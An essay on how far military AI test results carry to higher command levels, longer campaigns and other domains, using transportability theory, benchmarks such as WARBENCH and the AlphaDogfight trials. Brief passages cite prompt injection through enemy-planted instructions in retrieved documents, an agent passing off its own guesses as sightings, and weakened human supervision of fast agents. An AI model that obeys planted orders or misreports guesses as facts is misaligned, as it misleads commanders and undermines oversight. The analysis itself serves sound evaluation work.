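# How far military AI test results carry over to higher command, longer campaigns and other domains

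## Military AI tests and the wider claims built on them

Military test and evaluation measures how a weapon, sensor or software performs, so that armed forces can judge whether to rely on it. Much of what they now have to judge is artificial intelligence (AI). The US Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War, but both names remain in use.

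Most public test results for military AI come from narrow settings, such as one aircraft, one short engagement, or one planning task with a clear right answer. People often cite them to support much wider claims about commanding a whole war or making decisions in a nuclear crisis. The test setting is the set of conditions in which testers measured a system, and the target setting is the set of conditions in which someone wants to rely on it. Transfer is the degree to which a test result still holds in the target setting.

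### One tool at three levels of war

A decision-support system is software that gives a commander assessments or options but does not itself act. One example is a tool that recommends which weapon should strike which target. A crew enters a list of targets, such as three enemy missile launchers, and a list of what is available, such as two fighter aircraft and a battery of rocket artillery. The tool returns pairings, and people decide whether to act on them.

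Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers single engagements, where the tool has to find an available weapon that can hit a launcher before it drives away. The operational level covers linked actions across a theatre, a region the size of the western Pacific. A commander at this level decides which launchers to strike this week so that a landing force can reach a port, and how many long-range missiles to save for later. The strategic level covers war aims, escalation and national resources, and the question there may be whether to strike launchers on the enemy's home territory at all. An instructor can mark a bad pairing of weapon and target as wrong, but competent people disagree on the strategic question beforehand and may still disagree after the war.

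A campaign is a series of linked military actions taken over days to months to achieve one aim. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and multi-domain operations combine several of them. For example, a satellite finds the launcher, a cyber operation disables the radar that protects it, and a ship fires the missile. Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In the example, one of the three launchers might carry a nuclear warhead, or the commander's options might include using one.

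### What each kind of test records

In a simulation, the software runs inside a computer model of the battlefield, so testers can repeat a scenario thousands of times and count hits, losses and mistakes. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) gives the example of a surveillance system watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, wants these systems to face thousands of similarly ambiguous scenarios before use. The method's weakness is that simulated launchers and trucks behave only in ways the model allows.

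A live trial uses real equipment and crews on a range, so testers can learn whether the data links, radios and guns work together and how long the whole process takes. The US Army has been trying out its Next Generation Command and Control system in live-fire training with two infantry divisions. Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, reports that the time from detecting a target to firing on it has dropped from minutes to milliseconds, but a paragraph later says it has dropped from minutes to seconds. An officer from one of the divisions told Osborn that fire missions are now faster and more accurate, but gave no figure for accuracy. Public accounts of live trials often leave out such figures, even though the trials can produce them.

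Staff experiments sit between these two. Trained crews work through planning or targeting problems with and without the software, usually against a simulated enemy. A real counterpart to the running example is DASH 2 (the second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which the US Air Force held in Las Vegas in summer 2025. Six industry teams and one military team built tools to "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. The organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, and measured speed, quantity and quality. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, and was about as accurate as they were.

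A human baseline is the score people get on the same task under the same conditions. Without one, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret, since 70% may be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. The next experiment in the series, DASH 3, took place in September 2025 and set a harder task, which was to produce courses of action (candidate plans for a commander) that combined several domains. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans passed. The gap is large, but it compares the best tools with typical human performance. Henley doesn't say how many problems were used or how the judges decided which plans were valid.

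A question benchmark needs no crew. Testers give an AI model a fixed set of written questions or scenarios and score the answers. Callahan explains that they score qualities such as reasoning and factual accuracy within a chosen subject area, and often reduce the result to a percentage. Some benchmarks record a tendency instead of a score. Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies built one on foreign policy decisions, in which language models recommended escalation more readily to the United States or the United Kingdom than to China, Russia or India.

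The last main kind is the wargame, a simulated conflict in which people or AI models make decisions and then face the consequences. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) describes the US military as making heavy use of wargames, combined with exercises and modelling, to explore problems and inform decisions. Observers mostly record the players' choices, the order in which they made them and the reasons they gave. There is seldom a known right answer to score those choices against, and a single game shows only one of the many ways the conflict could go.

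### Four steps beyond the test setting

Moving from a result like DASH 2 to a claim about war in general may involve up to four separate steps, each of which changes the problem the weapon-matching tool has to solve.

| Step | What changes for the weapon-matching tool |
|---|---|
| To a higher decision level | The question is no longer which weapon can destroy a launcher but whether destroying it serves the aims of the war, and no answer key exists for that. |
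| To a longer campaign | Every recommendation uses up missiles and shows the enemy something about how the force fights, so today's answer changes tomorrow's problem. |
| To more domains | The tool has to compare options that differ in kind, such as a missile and a cyber operation, using data from organisations that count and report differently. |
| To WMD decisions | One wrong recommendation can outweigh every right one before it, and nuclear war offers almost no past cases to test against. |

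These steps are independent. A battery could use the tool for six months entirely at the tactical level, while a president's decision about a single strike is strategic even if it takes only an hour. Evidence that the tool works across one step is therefore not evidence about the other three.

Public statements about military AI tests tend to mix the results with wider claims. Colonel Jonathan Zall, one of the Air Force officers behind DASH 2, said that the service was shaping "the future of decision advantage in joint and coalition operations". Joint operations involve several armed services and usually several domains, whereas the experiment tested one function on roughly 20 problems. In Henley's account of DASH 3, the speed of the tools becomes essential to "maintaining a strategic advantage", although the crews were planning battles and had no say over war aims or national resources.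 It would be unfair to read "strategic" as a doctrinal term in this kind of press-office language, but a reader who does not know the difference will think that AI has been tested at strategy.

Extrapolating from one test can also underestimate how well machines will do on another. Machines matched people in DASH 2, then produced valid answers at about twice the human rate in DASH 3, where the task widened to plans across several domains. The tools also changed between the two tests, and the scoring may have, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the task. The results do show that machines' performance relative to people can change considerably between similar tasks.

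### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out this kind of inference in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument linking the two. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. A standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), limits the claim to safety "for a given application in a given operating environment". An aircraft is therefore safe only for certain flights in certain conditions, and a new use needs a new argument.

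Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, apply the format of claim, argument and evidence to military AI and describe how it fails when one part is missing. A claim has no basis without evidence, while evidence collected without a claim satisfies a procedure but informs nobody. They worry most about cases that have both a claim and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because these look complete. They write that evidence always comes from a particular version of a system, tested under particular conditions, at certain sampled points and with certain measures. It supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches real operations.

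DASH 2 is not enough to show that the weapon-matching tool can choose weapons as well as trained crews throughout a month-long theatre campaign. The version on trial was two weeks old. For one tool, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so a later release could behave very differently, for better or worse. The trial took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The organisers measured the recommendations and the crews' workload, but had no way to measure whether a force that followed such recommendations for a month would still have the right missiles in stock.

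Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but for the same 20 or so problems, or about 300 solutions per problem. The effective sample size for estimating how often the tool will fail on a new problem is therefore closer to 20 than to 6,000. Even a tool that handled all 20 correctly could have a true failure rate of about 14%, because a tool with that rate would still get through 20 independent problems without a failure about 5% of the time.

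More testing of the same kind would solve only part of this problem. Let *p* be the tool's success rate in the test setting and *p* + *d* its rate in the target setting, where *d* is the difference made by the change of setting. Further trials in Las Vegas would estimate *p* more precisely but give no information about *d*. Learning about *d* requires an argument about how the two settings compare, or a test in conditions closer to the target. Excellent test results therefore prove little about the target setting when the argument linking the two is weak.

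The best-known failure of this kind in military engineering, which did not involve AI, is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in a speech on safety cases to the nuclear industry, discussed the loss of Nimrod XV230 on 2 September 2006. He had led the official inquiry, and in the Nimrod Review he found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The people who drew it up had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Those 30 years of flying were real evidence, but nobody had examined whether they showed that the aircraft had no serious hazard.

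### The Agent Network announcement

On 25 June 2026, the US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a set of AI agents, programs that pursue an assigned goal through many steps with little supervision. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials plan to begin with military decision-making and predictive targeting.

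Agent Network's intended scope is much wider than anything in the DASH experiments. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's website describes it as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so this range covers both tactical and operational decisions, over periods from minutes to months. The weapon-matching tool would be one small part of such a network.

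Officials promised that the project would undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout its development and fielding. The announcement contains no test results and does not specify the test conditions, measures or pass marks. In terms of an assurance case, the department has made a broad claim and promised evidence but has not yet published the argument connecting them. Richard and colleagues, whose paper opens with this promise, reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions on which established testing rests, and that the public record supports only narrow claims about such systems. They ran no experiments and worked from public documents, so classified testing may be further along than they could see.

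Commanders are already using AI in operations, before it is known how far the test results carry over. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, used the AI model Claude in Operation Epic Fury through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and analysis platform. Other offices are building their own AI agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence security official from outside the project it covers, who said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

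One reason to move this fast is that a flawless assurance case would help little if a rival fielded useful tools years earlier. In the AI strategy of 9 January that set up Agent Network (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth argued that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the department to eliminate "blockers" to test and evaluation, data sharing, contracting and hiring so that experiments and fielding can go faster. But the same memorandum calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, so the model that testers examined in spring may no longer be the one that commanders use in summer.

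## When a test result can be carried to a new setting

A finding has external validity if it holds outside the conditions in which researchers obtained it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observed that scientists mostly discussed the subject by listing threats, or things that may go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. They instead worked out which assumptions, if true, would justify carrying a result over, although stating assumptions invites more criticism than listing threats. They call such a result transportable. Their theory sometimes lets an analyst calculate how much a tool's success rate will differ between the test setting and the target setting.

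Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where the population is older. Researchers can observe New Yorkers but cannot run a second trial there. Military testers are in a similar position. They can run the weapon-matching tool on a range and study past wars, but they cannot run next year's campaign as an experiment.

### Selection diagrams

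In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. A simple one for the weapon-matching tool has three variables. X is whether a crew uses the tool, Y is whether the crew correctly pairs a weapon with a target, and Z is the kind of war, which may be conventional (between regular armies) or irregular (against fighters who live among civilians). Arrows run from X to Y and from Z to Y, because the tool and the kind of war both affect whether the crew gets the pairing right.

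A selection diagram is a causal diagram with extra nodes, labelled S, that mark the differences between two settings. The analyst draws an arrow from an S node to any variable whose causes may work differently in the target setting. If the test consisted mostly of conventional cases and the campaign will consist mostly of irregular ones, an S node points at Z, the kind of case. An analyst who leaves Y, the tool's performance, without an S node assumes that the tool does equally well in both settings on cases of the same kind. That assumption would fail if the enemy jammed the tool's data feeds during the campaign and nobody had jammed them in the test, and the analyst would then have to add an S node pointing at Y.

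If every variable has an S node, the analyst knows of nothing the two settings share, and the test results are no help. Drawing the diagram takes knowledge that the test cannot supply, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that it is more demanding than drawing an ordinary causal diagram. The advantage is that each assumption appears as a missing S node, which critics can see and dispute.

### The transport formula

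The simplest case is one where the S node points only at Z, testers can observe Z, and using the tool does not affect Z. The success rate in the target setting is then:

P∗(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P∗(z)

- P is a probability in the test setting, and P∗ is a probability in the target setting.
- y is the outcome of interest, here a correct pairing, and the vertical bar means "given".
- do(x) means that someone sets X deliberately, as when organisers order a crew to use the tool. Crews who chose for themselves might use it only on easy problems, which would make it look better than it is.
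- P(y | do(x), z) is the tool's success rate in the test on cases of kind z.
- P∗(z) is the share of cases of kind z in the target setting.
- Σ_z means multiplying the last two numbers for every kind of case and adding up the results.

The answer is an average of the tested success rates, weighted by how common each kind of case will be in the campaign.

In an invented example, testers run the tool on 200 cases, 180 conventional and 20 irregular. It succeeds in 171 of the conventional cases (95%) and 12 of the irregular ones (60%), so its overall success rate in the test is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, or 91.5%. Planners expect 40% of the cases in the campaign to be conventional and 60% irregular, so the expected success rate there is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.74, or 74%. So *d* is −17.5 percentage points, and the failure rate triples from 8.5% to 26%, although the tool's success rate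 on each kind of case is unchanged.

The 74% is also much less certain than the 91.5%, because more than half of its weight rests on just 20 irregular cases. The usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way for the test average and about 13 points for the campaign estimate. If the testers had split the same 200 cases evenly between the two kinds, the margin on the campaign estimate would have been about 6 points. A test whose mix resembles the target is therefore more useful than a larger test of the easy cases.

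*Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) did this kind of calculation with a real trial of two chemotherapies for breast cancer. About a quarter of the women in the trial were 60 or older, compared with 60% in a national cancer registry. In the trial, the risk of dying within six years was 1.3 percentage points higher with one treatment than with the other, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.2. Re-weighting the trial's patients to resemble those in the registry nearly doubled the difference, to 2.4 points, and widened the interval, which then ran from −0.3 to 5.5. Neither interval rules out that the treatments are equally good.

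### Choosing and counting the kinds of case

The formula works only if Z itself makes some cases harder than others. Pearl and Bareinboim show the danger by replacing age with language skill in the Los Angeles trial. Language skill doesn't affect how a patient responds to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, a New York patient and a Los Angeles patient with equal skills will differ in age and may respond differently.

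Testers of the weapon-matching tool could make the same mistake by sorting cases into "urban" and "rural" when the difficulty depends on how many civilians are nearby. A success rate from an evacuated town would then mislead anyone planning to fight in an inhabited one. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because one set of observations can fit two diagrams that require different formulas. The variable may also describe the people using the software. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates an experiment in which the variable is the years of experience of the people trying out an AI tool.

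The tool itself can also change the mix of cases. If it makes strikes on launchers in open country very effective, the enemy may start hiding launchers in towns. The analyst then needs P∗(z | do(x)), the share of each kind of case once the force is using the tool, because P∗(z), the share from before the tool arrived, is out of date. Observers can record the new share after fielding. Before then, the best substitute is probably a wargame in which the opposing players are free to adapt.

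Planners don't know what mix of conventional and irregular cases a future war will bring, but they can try several. In the invented example, every ten-point shift from conventional to irregular cases lowers the expected success rate by 3.5 points, so planners can see how bad a wrong forecast would be. This is harder for chatbots and other open-ended uses of language models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what a user types next may depend on the model's last answer, the interface and the workflow. An analyst can assign a probability to every possible input, but that isn't evidence that real users will behave that way.

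### Cases that nobody tested

Suppose the campaign also includes hybrid cases, in which a state uses unmarked forces, cyberattacks or propaganda but stops short of open war. Planners now expect 40% conventional, 40% irregular and 20% hybrid cases, but the test contained no hybrid ones. The formula requires a success rate for every kind of case in the target setting. The conventional and irregular cases contribute 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62, and the hybrid cases contribute 0.2 multiplied by an unknown success rate, which more conventional trials would not help to estimate.

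An analyst can still set limits on the overall success rate by assuming that the tool fails in every hybrid case, which gives 62%, or succeeds in every one, which gives 82%. This range holds however the tool performs in hybrid cases, but a commander may find it too wide to be useful.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, compared three other ways to handle a group that is missing from the trial data. They took a trial of text messages that offered either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a clinic, and removed all the women from its data. They then tried to predict the effect at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. An analyst with no data on women can narrow the claim to men, assume that women respond as men do, or fill the gap with a simulation model built on outside knowledge. Because the original trial had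 included women, the researchers could check the answers.

The home kits worked better for men, so both of the simpler options overestimated the benefit for the clinic as a whole. The simulation's estimate was nearly right when its outside information was accurate and too high when it was not. Zivich and colleagues argue that the simpler options only look more cautious, since each amounts to a simulation in which the missing group makes no difference. Even if the claim is narrowed, the clinic still has to offer women something, and a commander who faces a hybrid case still has to choose a weapon or hold fire.

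More recent work replaces the yes-or-no verdict of the original theory with a range. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a way to calculate limits on the error rate of a classifier, software that sorts inputs into categories, in a new setting. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the analyst states how far conditions might shift and gets an interval that holds for every target setting within that limit. The intervals contained the true value in tests on artificial data and on one ecological dataset. The guarantee lapses if conditions shift further than the analyst allowed, which is a serious weakness against an enemy trying to cause surprise. The method also assumes that the test and target settings share the same variables, so it cannot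 cover something that was entirely absent from the test.

### Four classes of parameter

A parameter is a measured quantity used to predict performance, such as an error rate, a hit probability or the time a human needs to review advice. Pearl and Bareinboim's theory suggests sorting parameters into four classes by how the test and target settings differ.

| Class | When it applies | Example for the weapon-matching tool |
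|---|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | None of the differences between the settings affects the parameter. | The time the software takes to compute a pairing, on the same hardware and with the same number of targets |
| Carries over after re-weighting | The mix of cases differs, but testers tried every kind of case and know the new mix. | The overall success rate when the share of irregular cases rises from 10% to 60% |
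| Needs measuring again | The parameter exists in both settings, but its value changes in a way that nobody can calculate from the test. | The share of bad pairings that a crew notices after three weeks of little sleep |
| Has no counterpart in the test | The test contained nothing that corresponds to the parameter. | The number of long-range missiles left for a landing in the fourth week |

Pearl and Bareinboim use the term "direct transportability" for a parameter that has the same value in both settings. Re-weighting applies when measured variables, such as the kind of war, account for every relevant difference. If an S node points straight at the outcome, no such variables exist, and someone has to collect new data in the target setting. "Trivial transportability" applies to parameters that analysts can estimate from the target's own data alone, which makes the experiment unnecessary.

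The theory does not cover the last class, because a selection diagram starts from a causal diagram that both settings share. A test in which each problem starts with a full stock of missiles has no variable for how many are left after a month. Measuring again would help only after someone had designed a different test and decided what to record. Hybrid cases are less of a problem if they have a correct answer, because they yield a success rate like any other, and that parameter only needs to be measured again. If experts cannot agree on a correct answer, the parameter has no counterpart in the test.

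A parameter's class depends on which two settings are being compared. Computing time carries over unchanged from one week to the next, but needs measuring again if the army moves the software from a data centre to a laptop in a vehicle. An analyst can sometimes avoid new measurements by making a stronger assumption, for example that lack of sleep lowers every crew's detection rate by the same amount. Pearl and Bareinboim allow such assumptions, because their conditions are designed for the worst case, in which any variable may alter the effect of any other. The analyst then needs evidence for the stronger assumption.

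The most harmful mistake is to re-weight a parameter that needed measuring again, because this produces a precise number with no sign that it is wrong. A small trial in the target setting can guard against this. If the tool still gets about 60% of irregular cases right, re-weighting is reasonable. If it gets 30%, the diagram is missing some difference between the settings.

### WARBENCH and the type of conflict

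*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In one scenario, government troops short of ammunition must reopen a road to the airport, and the rebels blocking it hold a building next to a maternity hospital. Each model wrote its own course of action. Three language models then marked it out of ten, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting friendly troops. Dividing the marks by ten gave a score between 0 and 1.

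All nine models scored highest on wars between states and lowest on hybrid conflicts. The table gives the results for the best model, the best model with openly available weights, and one small enough to run on a laptop.

| Type of conflict | Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between states | 19 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Civil war | 55 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
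| Insurgency | 50 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Hybrid | 12 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.84 on wars between states, but its weighted average over all 136 scenarios was 0.70. The ranking of the models carries over much better than the scores, and is the same in all 11 groups of scenarios that Li and colleagues report, which cover type of conflict, terrain and the balance of forces. A test on any one type of conflict would therefore have been enough to choose between these models, but not to estimate how often the chosen model would be wrong in another type.

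It is less clear that the type of conflict causes the drop. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have read more about wars between states, and that combatants are harder to identify in the other types. But Claude Opus 4.6's score also fell from 0.95 when the two sides were roughly equal to 0.76 when one outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Insurgencies tend to be unequal, and the published scores cover only one factor at a time, so the type of conflict may partly be a proxy for the balance of forces, as language skill was for age.

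The quality of information made an even larger difference. When Li and colleagues deleted 60% of the sentences in each scenario, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Replacing 40% of the facts with conflicting reports lowered it to 0.48. Re-weighting the results of a test with complete and accurate information could not have predicted either score.

WARBENCH has several weaknesses. It includes only 12 hybrid scenarios and 19 wars between states. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models being tested, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that a model judging its own output may favour itself, a bias that calibration alone cannot remove. Li and colleagues compared automated judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that they agreed 89% of the time on average. That check covered whether a plan broke the laws of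 war, but not the tactical scores in the table.

Li and colleagues also cut large wars down to local engagements, using the Handan Campaign of 1945, for example, to represent part of the Chinese Civil War. Even the scenarios taken from long wars therefore test tactical decisions. They report no human baseline, so officers might show the same drop from wars between states to hybrid conflicts. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those they used, so the size of the drop may have changed. The strongest part of the evidence is that the drop appeared in all nine models, which were very different from one another.

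Newer models' scores also depend on the mix of questions. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models packets of ten to twelve planning documents and asked for a mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. They scored the results against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements written by experts. The models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that called for a judgment found in none of the documents. Every model showed this decline. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of all requirements, but a different mix of requirements would have changed that figure.

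Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked their scoring more thoroughly. Their automated judge agreed with the majority of a panel of four planners at least as well as the planners agreed with one another, and a judge from a second company produced nearly the same ranking. Their study has no human baseline either. A content filter cut off every answer by Claude Fable 5.1 on one of the ten scenarios and four out of five on another, although the model otherwise scored about as well as Claude Opus 5. Testing only the other eight scenarios would not have revealed this problem.

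### Eight assumptions about the system under test

Re-weighting also requires x to be the same thing in both settings. Webster-Clark and colleagues list this condition, which is easy to meet with a drug, since a pill from the same batch is the same in another city, but much harder to meet with AI agents that choose their own tools and remember earlier work. Richard and colleagues drew their eight assumptions from 240 practices in 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and kept an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it.

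Testers cannot try everything, so they assume that a system's behaviour falls into classes and that one example can stand for each class. But an agent's behaviour is a sequence of steps, and sequences that look alike may have very different consequences. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and also moving the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who files both proposals under "reassign a unit" and checks only the first will miss the dangerous one.

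Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs. But an agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult, so changing the weather in a test may also change what the agent reads, making it hard to tell which change affected the result. The documents the agent retrieves may also contain instructions planted by an enemy, which a language model can mistake for orders. In integration testing, testers similarly assume that the set of connected systems is fixed before deployment. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules, and the list of connections that testers certified is out of date.

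Statistical methods assume that repeated trials are independent samples from a process that stays the same. Each step an agent takes feeds into the next, so a small random difference early on can grow into a different plan. Two staffs that give an agent the same problem may receive different options even if neither made a mistake. If the agent also remembers earlier trials, twenty runs contain less information than twenty independent ones, and the usual formulas understate the margin of error.

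Test evidence normally counts as current until someone declares a change to the system, such as a new software version. But an agent with memory can change without any such declaration. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the ships in an area while officers take turns on watch. It passes on its own guesses along with actual sightings, and the next officer cannot tell them apart. The accumulated guesses affect what the agent does next, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Such an agent's success rate may therefore need to be measured again even if the mix of cases has not changed.

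Scoring a test requires a stable objective, but agents divide a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as the situation develops, which is part of their value to a headquarters. An agent may change its priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can look the same either way. A tester who scores the output against the original goal may mark a sensible adaptation as an error, or a misreading as a success.

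Composability is the assumption that a part tested alone behaves the same way when combined with others. Conventional components exchange data in a format that engineers fix in advance, but agents often exchange ordinary sentences that they write as they go. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, one agent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but they rest on different assumptions about where the force will be, and the conflict appears only when another agent combines them.

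The last assumption is that a human can supervise the system, which requires knowing what it is doing and having the authority and time to step in. If an agent proposes reassigning units whenever their status changes, the officer who approves its proposals has to work at its pace, and has the least time for each proposal when the fighting is heaviest. A high approval rate is hard to interpret because it could result from a reliable agent or from officers who have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues suggest recording which proposals officers reject and why.

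These problems are mostly deduced from how agents work, and the size of each effect in a real headquarters is unknown. Some also depend on design choices. Engineers could restore much of what the test methods assume by wiping an agent's memory after every watch, fixing its list of sources and forbidding it to call on other agents. But the agent tracking the ships would then start from nothing every few hours. Richard and colleagues prefer to keep these abilities and make narrower claims about what the agent can do.

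## From a simulator to one real aircraft

The smallest step beyond a test setting is to replace the simulator with reality while keeping the task and the level of war the same. The US military has publicly taken this step with dogfighting, in which two fighter aircraft within sight of each other manoeuvre for a shot. AI agents beat human pilots in a simulator in 2020, and in 2023 AI agents flew a real jet against a crewed one.

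### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator and practice opponents that their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built for the eight competing teams. The two best teams used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so a team's software could fight tens of thousands of practice battles.

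On 20 August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the agency's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, praising the AI's skill "in this limited environment". Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes Justin Mock, who commentated on the event for DARPA, as saying that the trials were not "definitive" about what AI pilots would be able to do.

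Five fights are a small sample. An agent that wins only 55% of its fights would win five in a row about 5% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation because the runner-up, built by Lockheed Martin, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. But each result compares software with one highly trained pilot over a few minutes, so the human baseline is limited.

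### What the simulator supplied

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), written by the team that built the Lockheed Martin agent, reports that the simulator gave agents the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor noise. Agents could act on this information 50 times per simulated second. A pilot in a real dogfight has to keep the enemy in view while turning hard, and often loses if the enemy goes out of sight.

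The simulator also replaced gunfire with geometry. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, extending from its nose. If *r* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

(3,000 − *r*) / 2,500

Damage fell from 1 at 500 feet to 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet, so the rule strongly rewarded getting close. Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents and kept shooting. In the final against Lockheed Martin's agent, it scored slightly fewer hits but did more damage with each, because the Lockheed agent tended to break off inside 800 feet. Heron's agent often finished these fights with little health left, which still counted as a win.

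A pilot whose life was at risk might judge those fights differently. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered a team, notes that head-on shots are difficult and that fighter pilots rarely use them. Pope and colleagues suggest that their more cautious agent would suit situations where self-preservation matters most. In the WARBENCH tests of language models, the ranking carried over between types of conflict better than the scores did, but here even the ranking of the top two agents might not carry over from simulated damage to real collisions.

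The human pilots wore virtual-reality headsets, which GTRI notes they do not normally train with. The organisers tried to compensate with a display meant to give the pilots the same information as the AI, including an icon pointing towards an opponent who was out of view. A real cockpit has no such icon, so it is hard to tell whether the set-up helped or hurt the pilots overall.

Some results did not carry over from one computer to another. Pope and colleagues ran the same neural network with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about 0.000001. The network issued 50 new commands every second, and over a fight these differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and trained its agents on values cut to a fixed number of decimal places.

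### Flights on the X-62A

DARPA had planned to test its agents on small drones next, but went straight to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 flight tests with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew dogfights, while agents from AFRL's own programme fought beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors to find each other. In these tests, the X-62A faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons.

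DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the team had no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". It does not describe these differences or give their size.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, the first in December 2022. That is a lot of work for the move from a simulator to one real aircraft, which is the smallest possible step. The amount of work does not measure the gap between simulation and flight, because some of it went into safety rules for the AI and a long change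 to the code may have little effect on how well an agent fights.

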